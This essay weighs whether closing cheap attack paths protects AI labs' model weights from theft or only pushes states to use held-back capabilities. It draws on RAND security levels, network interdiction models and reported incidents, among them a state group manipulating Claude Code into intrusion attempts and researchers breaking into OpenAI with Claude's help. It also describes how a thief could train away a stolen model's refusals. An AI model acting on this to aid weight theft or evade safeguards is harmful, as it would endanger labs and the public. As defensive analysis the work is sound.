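# Whether closing cheap attack paths protects AI labs or only pushes states to use held-back capabilities

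## The two views and how well AI labs are protected now

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Leading American AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on chips and staff to produce them, then store them as files. Anyone who copies the files and has enough hardware can run the model. Security specialists therefore treat the theft of weights as a separate problem from leaks of customer data or chat logs, and they disagree about how far ordinary security work can prevent it.

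The disagreement is about hardening, which means changes that close a way into a lab or make it more expensive, slower or easier to notice. One view is that closing the easy ways in stops most attackers and makes theft expensive for the rest. The other is that a determined state will use methods it has been holding back and get the weights anyway.

### What a thief gets

Zougkalas (2026) points out in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* that a thief gets much of a model's technological value without paying to develop it. For a state, the chance to use the model unsupervised may matter more than the savings. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group that it attributes, with high confidence, to the Chinese state. The group had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into trying to break into roughly thirty organisations,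 and a small number of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the group was using its product. With a copy of the weights, the group could have run the model on its own machines, where Anthropic could not monitor it.

Many safeguards also sit outside the weights. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the public and restricts Claude Mythos 5 to invited organisations, but the two have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document of the same name. They differ in their classifiers, separate programs that screen traffic and block dangerous requests. So a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5. The copy would keep any refusals that the developer trained into the weights, but the thief could train them away.

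Chinese officials have noticed what these models can do. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen was describing a danger to China and did not allege that anyone had used either model against it, so his remark is evidence only of interest in the capability. Cryptography has since given states another motive to seek AI labs' models. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries at leading AI companies threaten cryptographic systems. A state that held the model behind such a discovery might be able to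 repeat it.

No one can undo a theft of weights, but a company can withdraw access to a model. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at its data-labelling suppliers had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a string of characters that lets software send requests to a model. The key gave access to Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, for roughly two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it and closed the route the same day. Anthropic could not have done this if the contractors had copied the weights. A thief with a copy has a model as good as the developer's original and can make more copies at almost no cost.

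Labs replace their best models within months, so stealing a model a year after its release gives the thief a smaller commercial and strategic advantage than stealing it in the first week. The danger the model poses fades more slowly. A model that can help someone attack a power grid can still do so after its developer has moved on to a better one, at least until defenders have caught up.

### Cheap paths and the reserve

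An attack path is a complete route from outside a lab to what the attacker wants, including any supplier or person it runs through. A cheap path needs little money, skill or secrecy. The usual examples are stolen passwords and known but unpatched flaws. The contractors' route in April was also cheap, because a handful of people at a supplier found a security hole in a platform they already used for work.

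The reserve is the set of capabilities that a state holds but does not use routinely. It includes secret exploits, insiders whom the state has placed or could recruit, and teams for close-access operations, which need people or equipment physically near the target. Suppose an intelligence service finds a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed, in a widely used program for logging in to company networks. The service writes a working exploit but rarely uses it, because each use gives the target or a third party a chance to discover it. Discovery burns the capability, meaning that the maker issues a fix and the service loses its way into every customer who installs it.

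An attacker blocked by hardening can give up or switch to another method, target, time or prize. Switching is called displacement, and escalation is displacement to a path that uses held-back capabilities. Even when the attacker eventually succeeds, hardening may have an effect by making the attack use more money, time, people or secret capability, which is called cost imposition.

### RAND's classes and levels

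The usual scale for measuring AI labs' security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with long ties to national security work. The report sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and matches each class to a security level (SL1 to SL5). A lab has reached SL3, for instance, if it can probably stop most OC3 operations.

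| Attacker class | Who this is | Rough size of one operation | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, mostly arms of states | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
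| OC5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The classes describe operations rather than countries. The same state can appear in the fourth row for a routine operation and in the fifth when its leaders want something badly enough, which is close to what the escalation view predicts for frontier weights. Budget is also a poor guide to the gap between SL3 and SL4. It rises only tenfold between OC3 and OC4, and a rich criminal group could find $10 million. But the group could not easily buy a state's legal cover, access to communications networks, people trained in recruiting spies, or tools built up for other purposes over many years.

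### The arguments

The protection view, in its strongest form, runs as follows.

1. Most attackers who might go after a lab's weights depend on cheap paths.
2. Once the lab has closed those, every path that remains costs more.
3. Attackers who face a higher cost steal less often, or later.

So closing cheap paths protects the weights, and does so even against attackers it cannot stop outright.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of the company's safety goals, comes close to stating the first premise. It describes security as "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link" and concludes that the company must "get a large number of small things right". Anthropic hopes to stay highly protected against "most attackers' attempts" to steal weights, but declines to promise any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. The second and third premises are reconstructions.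 RAND's scale presupposes something like the second, since each higher level takes a larger operation to beat. The third is ordinary economics, and it can fail where the buyer hardly cares about the price.

The escalation view starts from that possibility.

1. A few states have other paths, which draw on the reserve.
2. Frontier weights are valuable enough for those states to use them.
3. Hardening against cheap paths therefore changes the method of the theft and leaves the outcome as it was.

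Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, accepts it. Anthropic seems to accept it too, judging by what it says its protections do not cover.

The second premise has more circumstantial support. The head of Strider, a firm that tracks state espionage, says that spies now target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA in response, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic also expects stealing the weights to become comparatively more attractive as it tightens customer checks and makes its models harder to distil (to train a rival model on their answers). But the blogger who summarises that point also thinks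 that GLM 5.3, a model already in free circulation, is as capable as Mythos 5. If that were right, a state would have little reason to use a held-back capability to steal Mythos 5. The premise seems more likely to hold for models that a lab keeps to itself. In August, Anthropic disclosed one such model, Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which the company will use only internally. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks its theft would be extremely bad.

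The third premise is a reconstruction, and it claims much more than the other two. Even Rosen, who is among the most pessimistic people quoted on the labs' defences, does not draw it. She concludes that the labs urgently need to harden further. The premise also doesn't follow from the first two alone. A state may have a secret exploit and want the weights, but still fail with the exploit or prefer to save it for a military network. It may also get inside by an expensive route and then meet a shared checkpoint, a control that every attack path must pass. One example is a limit on outgoing data from the systems that hold the weights, because an attacker must move very large files out of the building whether they got in through a recruited engineer or a zero-day. The escalation view can get from "states have other paths" to "the outcome stays the same" only by assuming that the reserve is ample,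 that it works about as well as the cheap path did, and that no later control stops both.

Both views can be true, because they mostly concern different attackers. The first is about "most attackers" and the second about "a few states", so a lab could shut out every criminal gang and still be open to two or three intelligence services. Whether that counts as success depends on which theft one fears. The number of attackers stopped favours the protection view, but a single theft is enough to lose the weights, and the few attackers who can still manage one are also the best able to use a stolen model at large scale. However, a state has good reasons to keep its copy secret, whereas a gang might sell its copy or post it online, where everyone could get it. The views conflict only over capable states that cannot use their held-back capabilities on every target. Closing a cheap path might lead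 those states to escalate, delay the theft or not attempt it at all.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of the two companies. According to Faisal's account of the story, two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both labs are at or just below SL3. On RAND's scale, this means they are protected, or nearly protected, against cybercrime syndicates, but not reliably against skilled hackers working for a government. Rosen was harsher and told the paper that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that the labs could do a lot more and that someone should require them to. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

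Anthropic disputed the characterisation, saying that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to a precise grade. But outsiders can miss weaknesses as well as controls, so the lack of access makes the rating less certain and does not mean it is too low. Outsiders cannot settle the matter from the company's own publications either, because its August risk report lists ten controls on the weights but blacks out the caveats on six of them, without indicating which six.

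The dispute depends partly on whether the labs are at SL3 or just below it. If they are at SL3, they have largely finished the work that the protection view recommends, and the remaining argument is about states. If they are below it, some attack paths that a criminal group could afford are still open, and closing them is worthwhile on either view. One reason to suspect that they are below it is a break-in at OpenAI in September 2026, which researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, carried out with the help of Anthropic's Claude (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). The break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026), and it fell well short of stealing the company's model weights. Still, three people with a commercial AI model are a much smaller operation than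 the ten professionals in RAND's description of OC3.

There is less dispute about states, because Anthropic has conceded the point in writing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* identifies the attackers that the company's protections for model weights are meant to stop. These protections belong to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a standard from Anthropic's own safety policy, which is separate from RAND's SL3. Anthropic adopted it in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4, as *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains. The standard covers cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use novel chains of zero-days. The risk report and Faisal agree on those exclusions, and also that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can currently keep such attackers out. Anthropic says it is investing heavily to be able to do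 so.

thezvi shortens this to "nation-state actors are considered beyond scope", which is slightly too broad. The exclusion names a method together with an actor. A state hacker who arrives with a stolen password is not on the list of exceptions, while one who arrives with an unknown flaw is. Anthropic has drawn its line almost exactly where the cheap paths end and the reserve begins. The exclusion of insiders may also explain part of the "just below", since RAND counts insiders in OC3 and therefore expects a lab at SL3 to cope with them.

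Anthropic's roadmap gives some idea of how fast this could change. In May 2026 the company was sceptical that isolated networks, which have no outside connection, were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built a prototype of its key workflows under extreme security practices, and it planned to start running some models in isolated environments in the near future. The prototype work mostly measured how much such isolation would reduce productivity, and the company postponed the matching physical security. Lost productivity is the main objection to going further, and it also applies to Rosen's own remedies. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) notes that cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving employees less access could all slow the development of new models. Anthropic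 has since added the physical security of its data centres to a list of improvements, and aims to complete "a strong majority" of that list by 1 July 2027.

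## How an attacker picks a path and what closing one changes

Both views predict what an attacker will do after a lab closes a cheap path. Writing the attacker's choice as arithmetic is one way to check those predictions.

### The choice between paths

Suppose an attacker puts a money value V on a copy of the weights. Every attack path offers some chance of success, s, at some full cost, c. The full cost covers staff and tools. It also covers expected exposure, meaning the chance that someone notices the operation multiplied by what discovery would cost the attacker in arrests, sanctions or burned capabilities. On average, the path is worth

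sV − c

to the attacker, who works this out for every open path, takes the one with the highest figure, and stays away if none is above zero.

If a lab closes an attacker's best path, worth $10m to the attacker, and the next best is worth $9m, the attacker loses $1m, however much the lab spent. The attacker still attacks and, if the two paths are equally likely to work, is just as likely to steal the weights. The attacker gives up only if the next best path is worth less than nothing. A lab can therefore close several paths without deterring anyone, then deter a whole class of attackers by closing one more.

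Rearranging the formula shows that a path is worth taking only if V is greater than c/s. For example, a path that costs $20m and works half the time attracts only attackers who value the weights at more than $40m. The open path with the lowest c/s determines how safe the lab is as a whole.

Rob Joyce, then head of the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA), described something close to this reasoning in a conference talk, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (2016). The Register (2016) quotes him as saying that big corporate networks offer many ways in that are "easier, less risky, and more productive" than zero-days. In the formula's terms, these paths have a lower cost, less exposure and a higher chance of success. Joyce had a reason to play down zero-days, since the NSA has a collection of them, and he was talking about ordinary companies that still had easier paths open. His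 remark is therefore better evidence of how a state chooses a path than of what it does once a lab has closed the easier ones.

### Five paths and three attackers

The numbers in this example are invented. A lab has five open attack paths, and each works half the time (s = 0.5). A stolen password costs the attacker $0.2m, a weak supplier $1m, a chain of zero-days $20m, a recruited insider $60m and a close-access operation $150m. A criminal group values the weights at $5m, a middling state programme at $100m and a leading state at $10bn. Before costs, the expected value of an attempt is therefore $2.5m, $50m and $5bn, respectively.

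The table gives each attacker's best expected gain, in millions of dollars, as the lab adds one measure after another.

| What the lab has done so far | Criminal group | Middling state programme | Leading state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 | 49.8 | 4,999.8 |
| Closed the password path | 1.5 | 49 | 4,999 |
| Closed the supplier path too | Stays away | 30 | 4,980 |
| Raised the zero-day path to $60m | Stays away | Stays away | 4,940 |
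| Cut s to 0.1 on every path | Stays away | Stays away | 940 |

Closing the password path stops nobody. Closing the supplier path as well stops the criminals, who would now have to spend $20m to win an expected $2.5m. Raising the cost of the zero-day path to $60m stops the middling programme. Raising it further would achieve nothing, because the attacker would switch to the insider path, which also costs $60m.

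None of the listed costs comes close to deterring the leading state, since even the close-access operation would cost only 3% of what the state expects to win. To keep this state out by cost alone, the lab would have to raise the cost of the cheapest path to $5bn, five times the largest budget in RAND's top class of attacker. Cutting the chance of success works much better. At s = 0.1, the state still attacks, but it fails nine times out of ten and its expected gain falls from about $5bn to about $1bn.

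A lower chance of success also makes the cheaper measures more effective. Suppose the lab starts with a shared checkpoint that cuts s to 0.1 on all five paths. The criminals then expect to win only $0.5m, so closing the password path is enough to stop them. The middling programme expects to win $10m, so closing the password and supplier paths is enough to stop it, and the lab can leave the zero-day path open.

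The example oversimplifies by giving every path the same chance of success. To an attacker who values the weights at $10bn, each extra percentage point in the chance of success is worth $100m. If an insider were one point more reliable than a stolen password, the leading state would use an insider from the start, and closing the password path would not change its method. This counts against the escalation view that hardening drives the state to use its held-back capabilities. But Joyce's remark suggests that real states do use cheap paths. Perhaps they try a cheap path first because the expensive ones will still be available if it fails, or perhaps a state loses far more by using a secret capability than the money it spent on it.

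### Steps that several paths share

Real attack paths overlap, although treating the five as separate is convenient. Operations researchers draw them as a network. The points are positions an attacker can hold, such as an employee's laptop or the machine that stores the weights, and the links are the steps between them. Each link has a cost, and the cost of a path is the sum of its links' costs.

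Israeli and Wood (2002), in *Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction*, study how to spend a limited defence budget on such a network. The defender moves first and makes some of the links more expensive. The attacker then takes the cheapest route that remains, and the defender wants that route to cost as much as possible. In symbols, the defender chooses which links to harden so as to

maximise (over hardening plans) the minimum (over routes) of Σ (cₑ + xₑdₑ)

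where the sum runs over the links on a route, cₑ is the ordinary cost of link e, dₑ is what hardening adds to it, and xₑ is 1 if the defender hardens the link and 0 otherwise. In the simplest version the defender can harden at most B links. The difficulty is that every hardening plan has its own cheapest route, and the number of plans explodes as the network grows. Israeli and Wood's algorithms solved the problem orders of magnitude faster than a direct attempt did.

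In the invented example, suppose the lab can add $5m to the cost of one step. If it picks the password step, the attacker switches to the supplier, and the cost of the cheapest path rises only from $0.2m to $1m. If it picks the last step, moving the files out of the building, the cost of all five paths rises by $5m because they all share that step. The cheapest path then costs $5.2m, and the criminals stay away. A lab that always hardens the cheapest path can miss the benefit of hardening a shared step.

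The approach is now common in computer security. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) reviews many versions of it for Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions on company networks. Most of the work it covers is about how a defender with a limited budget can reduce an attacker's options.

However, the attacker in Israeli and Wood's problem always attacks. A lab can use the answer to see how much cost it can impose, but it still has to compare that cost with sV to see whether any attacker would give up. The links can also represent risk instead of money. In *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games*, Hartmann and Naghizadeh (2026) give the example of smugglers, where a road's length is the logarithm of a probability of exposure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities,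 so the shortest route is the one on which smugglers are most likely to get through.

### Waiting to be attacked

Israeli and Wood assume the defender knows what each step costs the attacker, but a lab can only guess. Böhme and Moore (2010) include this uncertainty in their "iterated weakest link" model and find that it can be rational to leave some holes open and wait to see which one the attacker uses.

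In the model, the defender owns an asset worth $1m, which earns 5% per round. There are 25 possible attacks, each with its own defence. The cheapest attack has an expected cost of $15,000, the next $16,000, and so on. The defender knows the price of each defence but is unsure of the true cost of each attack, while the attacker knows the true costs. In each round, the attacker uses the cheapest unblocked attack if it is profitable. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The defender can then add defences before the next round.

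Without uncertainty, the defender blocks the eleven attacks that cost $25,000 or less, and nobody attacks. The table shows what happens as the defender's guesses get worse, both for a defender who must choose all defences at the start and for one who can add more later. Uncertainty is the standard deviation of the guesses, and the return is the loss avoided, minus security spending, as a percentage of that spending.

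| Uncertainty | One choice: defences | Rounds attacked | Return | Can add later: defences at start | Rounds attacked | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| $1,000 | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| $4,000 | 0 | 100% | – | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| $8,000 | 0 | 100% | – | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

When uncertainty is low, a defender who can choose defences only once buys an extra one to be safe. A defender who can wait buys fewer and suffers more than twice as many attacks, but still earns a better return because it learns from each attack where to put the next defence. When uncertainty is high, the defender with only one choice can't tell what to protect, so it protects nothing. Large upfront costs make waiting less attractive, and at moderate uncertainty they lead the defender to buy more protection at the start.

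Whether this applies to an AI lab depends on what the attacker takes. Böhme and Moore were thinking of threats like payment-card fraud, which moved elsewhere after British banks introduced chip cards. In their model, the defender loses 2.5% of the asset in each successful attack, so it can lose several rounds and learn from them. A thief who copies a model's weights takes everything in one round. *The Days Before Zero Day* (Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson, 2016) lists the conditions under which waiting makes sense, and one is that a successful attack is not catastrophic. Theft of frontier weights does not meet that condition. The contractors' misuse of Mythos Preview came much closer to meeting it, because Anthropic could shut off their access.

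The defender must also notice an attack to learn from it. *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* (2018) describes an earlier model in which the defender watches the evader's route in each round and learns the exact cost of every link on it. A lab learns nothing from a spy who copies the weights and leaves no trace. It can get the same information more safely by paying people to break in, as OpenAI does through its bug bounty programme. Böhme and Moore add that their model includes only the defender's own losses. If a stolen model would harm outsiders, a level of security that is rational for the lab may be too low for everyone else.

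Heitzenrater and colleagues extend the model to the period before a system goes live, when design reviews and tests reduce the defender's uncertainty and widen the gap between the cost of one attack and the next. With 8 reviews and 24 tests, only 3 defences are worth buying at launch, compared with 11 in the original model. Their formula raises the gap from $1,000 to about $3,600, so the four cheapest attacks cost $15,000, $18,600, $22,200 and $25,800, and only the first three are worth making for $25,000. They chose that formula because it gives diminishing returns and did not fit it to data, so the exact figure of 3 means little. But the mechanism is plausible for AI labs, since a lab that designs the storage for its weights carefully before it trains the model should have fewer paths to close afterwards.

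### Flaws that open many victims

Labs buy much of their software from the same companies as everyone else. An attacker who finds a flaw in a popular login system can use it against every customer of that system, so $20m may be a misleading price for the zero-day path. In *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief*, Schechter and Smith calculate what an exploit is worth to a thief who robs one victim after another until someone spots the flaw and the maker fixes it.

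Each theft brings in sL − pF on average, where L is the loot, p is the chance of conviction and F is the punishment expressed as money. Each use also has a chance d of exposing the exploit. The thief therefore gets a second attempt with probability 1 − d, a third with probability (1 − d)², and so on. These add up to 1/d attempts, which makes the exploit worth

(sL − pF) / d

in total. Doubling the chance of exposure halves its value, even if nobody ever catches the thief. Halving the chance of success cuts the value by at least half, because the expected punishment stays the same while the expected loot shrinks. The thief will go looking for an exploit only if this total is higher than the cost of finding one and making it work.

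This changes the invented example, in which the criminal group expects $2.5m from robbing the lab. The calculation here ignores punishment and assumes there are plenty of other victims just as rewarding. If each use has a 10% chance of exposing the exploit, the group can expect ten attempts worth $25m in all. A $20m chain of zero-days is then a good investment, and the lab again faces the criminals it had stopped by closing its password and supplier paths. If the chance of exposure is 20%, the group can expect only five attempts worth $12.5m in all, so it stays away. Much of the lab's protection against this group therefore depends on how quickly other victims notice break-ins and tell the software's maker.

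Schechter and Smith conclude that organisations known for detecting and reporting attacks make worse targets. A thief will want to leave them until last, and the thefts may end before then. Such a reputation helps a bank with many similar neighbours more than it helps a frontier lab, because an attacker who wants one particular model can't get it anywhere else.

Some thieves avoid the problem of exposure by automating the attack and hitting many victims before anyone can fix the flaw. They add victims until the extra loot no longer makes up for the extra risk of losing all of it. If every victim runs the same off-the-shelf defences, each extra victim adds very little risk, because an attack that gets past one will get past the rest. Schechter and Smith prefer customised defences, which cost more but which the thief can't buy and practise on. They also warn that traffic analysis may trace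 a thief who moves a large amount of stolen data, as a thief of model weights must, even on an anonymous network.

The calculation covers outsiders who want money. Schechter and Smith say that insiders, competitors and terrorists need separate treatment. A state that wants one lab's weights looks most like their competitor. Competitors care about a single target, so they have little reason to prefer flaws they could reuse elsewhere. Their cheapest way in may be a mistake in how the target has configured its systems or organised its staff, and buying better software does not fix such mistakes.

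### What attackers know about costs

The path-choice formula assumes that the attacker knows s and c for every path, and the attacker in Böhme and Moore's model does know the costs. Hartmann and Naghizadeh study the opposite case, in which the defender knows the true costs and the attacker has to predict them from past data.

The simplest example has two paths. The attacker trains a predictor until it always picks the cheaper path, and further training doesn't improve it. The predictor then ranks the two costs correctly but may misjudge the gap between them. Next, the defender adds 3 units to the cost of the cheaper path. The attacker should switch only if the original gap was less than 3 units, so an attacker who relies on the predictor picks the wrong path in a range of cases.

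In simulations on a grid with 70 possible routes and synthetic costs, the defender could harden five links. When the costs were hard to predict, attackers trained in this way chose routes that cost about 13 percentage points more than those chosen by attackers with a cruder predictor, which simply tried to get every cost right. Even with the cruder predictor, attackers' routes cost about 50% more than they would have with full information. Attackers who practised on hardened networks did somewhat better than either group, though on a map of real roads, also with synthetic costs, this advantage appeared in only one of the two settings tested.

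An attacker who is unsure of the costs may waste money, and a lab might be able to encourage this mistake. *Plan Interdiction Games* (2018) suggests that a defender could fake weaknesses to lure attackers into wasting effort on attacks that cannot succeed. It also says that how to compute such deceptions in general is an open problem.

Leading states are probably the hardest attackers to fool about what an attack path costs. Fortune (2016) reports that Joyce attributed the NSA's success to "knowing that network better than the people who set it up". If other leading services are as thorough, a lab should assume that they know the costs at least as well as it does. Criminals are more likely to misjudge the costs, but that doesn't always help the lab. Attackers act on the costs they expect, so if a lab quietly closes its supplier path, a criminal group that hasn't heard about it may still try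 that path. The group loses its money, but the lab has to stop an attack that better-informed criminals would not have started.

### Attackers with different costs

The price of an attack path depends on the attacker, but the five-path example gives each path the same price for everyone, and Böhme and Moore likewise rank the attacks in a single order. A criminal group could not easily hire a close-access team even if it had the $150m, whereas a state that already has an agent on the lab's staff may be able to use the insider path for very little.

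Suppose the insider path costs this state $1m instead of $60m. Once the lab has closed the password and supplier paths, the state turns to its insider. Making the zero-day path more expensive then has no effect on the state, although the same measure stopped the middling programme in the original example. Expected exposure also differs between attackers. A gang member who travels abroad risks prison, while an intelligence officer who works from their own country may risk little more than an indictment in a foreign court.

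A lab therefore needs to estimate the cost of each attack path separately for each kind of attacker it wants to stop. If it uses a single ranking, it will tend to fix the weaknesses that are cheap to exploit for the attackers it sees most often, and these may not be cheap for the attacker it fears most.

### Second tries

So far the attacker has picked one path and either succeeded or failed. In *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, Tan, Chin and Ling (2026) let the attacker change course after every failure. Each attempt on a control, such as a login check, takes time, and a slower attack is worth less. Repeated failures never improve the odds, and after a set number of them the control locks the attacker out. For networks that consist of parts joined in sequence or side by side, Tan and colleagues prove that the attacker does best by scoring every control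 within reach, trying the one with the highest score, and choosing again after each result.

A list of separate paths can understate the danger when the paths share a step. In one example, an attacker can either take a slow route that always works or break a first control, which is quick and also always works, and then try the 20 further controls behind it. The attacker gets one attempt at each of the 20, with a 10% chance of success. If the attacker treats these as 20 separate paths and counts breaking the first control again for each one, the slow route seems better, with a value of 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the attacker has to break the first control only once, and taking this into account raises the value to 0.177, more than twice as much. Each of the 20 attempts will probably fail, but the chance that at least one works is about 88%.

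The s in the formula should therefore be the chance of success for the whole campaign, not for a single attempt. In the invented example, the lab had cut the leading state's chance of success to 0.1 per attempt. If the state can make five independent attempts, its overall chance is about 0.41. At $60m each, the five attempts would cost at most $300m, a small fraction of the $10bn the state thinks the prize is worth.

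Second tries also resolve the worry that hardening might make theft more likely. The middling programme values the weights at $100m. Suppose that a stolen password works 40% of the time and the $20m chain of zero-days works 55% of the time. The password path is then worth $39.8m and the zero-day path $35m, so a programme with only one attempt uses the password. If the lab closes that path, the programme moves to the zero-days, which lowers its expected gain but raises the chance of theft from 40% to 55%.

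The result reverses if the programme can try more than once. It would start with the password and, if that failed, use the zero-days, which gives it a 73% chance of success overall. Closing the password path cuts this to 55%. Attackers of this kind can usually try again, so closing a cheap path will generally make theft less likely, even when the attacker escalates.

But the gain is modest against an attacker with many options. If the leading state can try all five of the original paths once each, and each works half the time, it gets the weights about 97% of the time. After the lab closes the two cheapest paths, the state still gets them about 88% of the time. Both figures assume the attempts fail for unrelated reasons. That assumption fails, in the lab's favour, when the paths share a checkpoint. A limit on outgoing data that stops a state's first attempt will probably stop the next four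 as well.

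## Which attackers are stopped when the easy paths close

The view that closing easy paths protects AI labs rests first on the premise that most attackers depend on those paths. An amateur with a list of stolen passwords and no other means has to give up when the passwords stop working. An intelligence service may use stolen passwords every week simply because they work, and still have other ways in. Closing the easy paths stops the service only if it has no other way in or is unwilling to use one. Evidence about which paths attackers use therefore supports the premise less strongly than evidence about which paths they are able to use.

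### Who can use which path

The fullest evidence on attackers' abilities comes from RAND (2024), whose report on model weights lists 38 methods that could help an attacker steal them. It scores each method from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker, from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. Here are five of the 38.

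| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using passwords or keys that someone has left exposed | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacking software that the target has not updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

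Amateurs have at least a 40% chance of succeeding with only three of the 38 methods. Two are in the first two rows of the table, and the third is social engineering, or tricking employees into helping. The number of methods with at least a 40% chance rises to five for professional opportunists (OC2), 19 for crime syndicates and insiders (OC3), 29 for routine state operations (OC4) and 36 for top-priority state operations.

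The big jump is between the second class of attackers, the opportunists, and the third, the crime syndicates. If a lab closed all five of the opportunists' methods, neither they nor the amateurs would have a method with better than a 40% chance of success. The syndicates would still have 14 methods, including zero-days, bribery and extortion. The premise therefore holds for the two weakest classes but looks doubtful for organised crime, which supporters of the protection view also hope to stop. In the invented example, the criminals stayed away because a chain of zero-days cost $20m. But RAND puts the market price of a single zero-day at between $10,000 and $2.5m, and a syndicate with a budget of $1m could afford some.

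The scores probably overstate what a typical gang could do to a frontier lab. RAND asked about an average technology company with only basic security, and each score describes the most capable attacker in its class. An attack also counts as a success if it only gets the attacker closer to the weights, and reaching them may take several steps. A syndicate that needed four steps and had a 70% chance at each would succeed 24% of the time. Criminals may therefore have many methods and still fail, but much of that failure would be due to the later defences.

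All the scores are expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, most of whom commented on only a minority of the methods. It then settled on a rough "center of mass" of their views, without calculating an average, and disregarded estimates that known attacks contradicted. The experts agreed more about the three weaker classes of attacker than about the two that cover states, and more about ordinary hacking than about spies and break-ins. The finding that amateurs depend on easy paths is therefore better supported than any particular score for a state's use of insiders.

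The scores for weaker attackers are probably out of date, because AI has become much better at hacking since 2024. A newer RAND study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), compared AI agents with humans in offensive cyber operations. It found that the AI available in April 2026 put such operations within reach of far more people than the language models of 2025 had, including people without special expertise. In RAND's previous study, participants had generally struggled even with AI assistance, and the benefit was not statistically significant. A September report by Anthropic (2026) on misuse of its models also describes attackers working faster and with fewer resources.

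How cheap an attack path is depends on the attacker's tools. If an amateur can pay for an AI agent that finds zero-days, then zero-days are a cheap path too, and a lab that has only fixed its passwords and installed its updates is still open to them. The three Hacktron researchers who broke into OpenAI with Claude's help were professionals, so their break-in doesn't show that an amateur could do the same. But it suggests that RAND's 2024 scores are a poor guide to what a small team can now attempt.

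### What a second login check stops

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) makes a stolen password less useful by asking for a second proof of identity, such as a code on the user's phone. In 2019 Google published a study of consumer accounts that it knew attackers had targeted. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) summarises Google's finding that MFA and similar login checks stopped 100% of automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted attacks. Phishing uses fake messages or websites to get people to hand over their passwords. The percentages are old, but it makes sense that the checks stopped a smaller share of targeted attacks. An attacker who concentrates on one person can learn which message that person will believe, and staff at a frontier lab are obvious targets for this.

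Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft studied workplace accounts instead. Victims often don't report break-ins, so the researchers couldn't just count complaints. They took accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022, had specialists review a sample of the sessions by hand, and scaled up the results with a method epidemiologists use for under-reported conditions. They estimated that attackers took over about 1% of accounts without MFA and 0.008% of accounts with it, a reduction of 99.2%.

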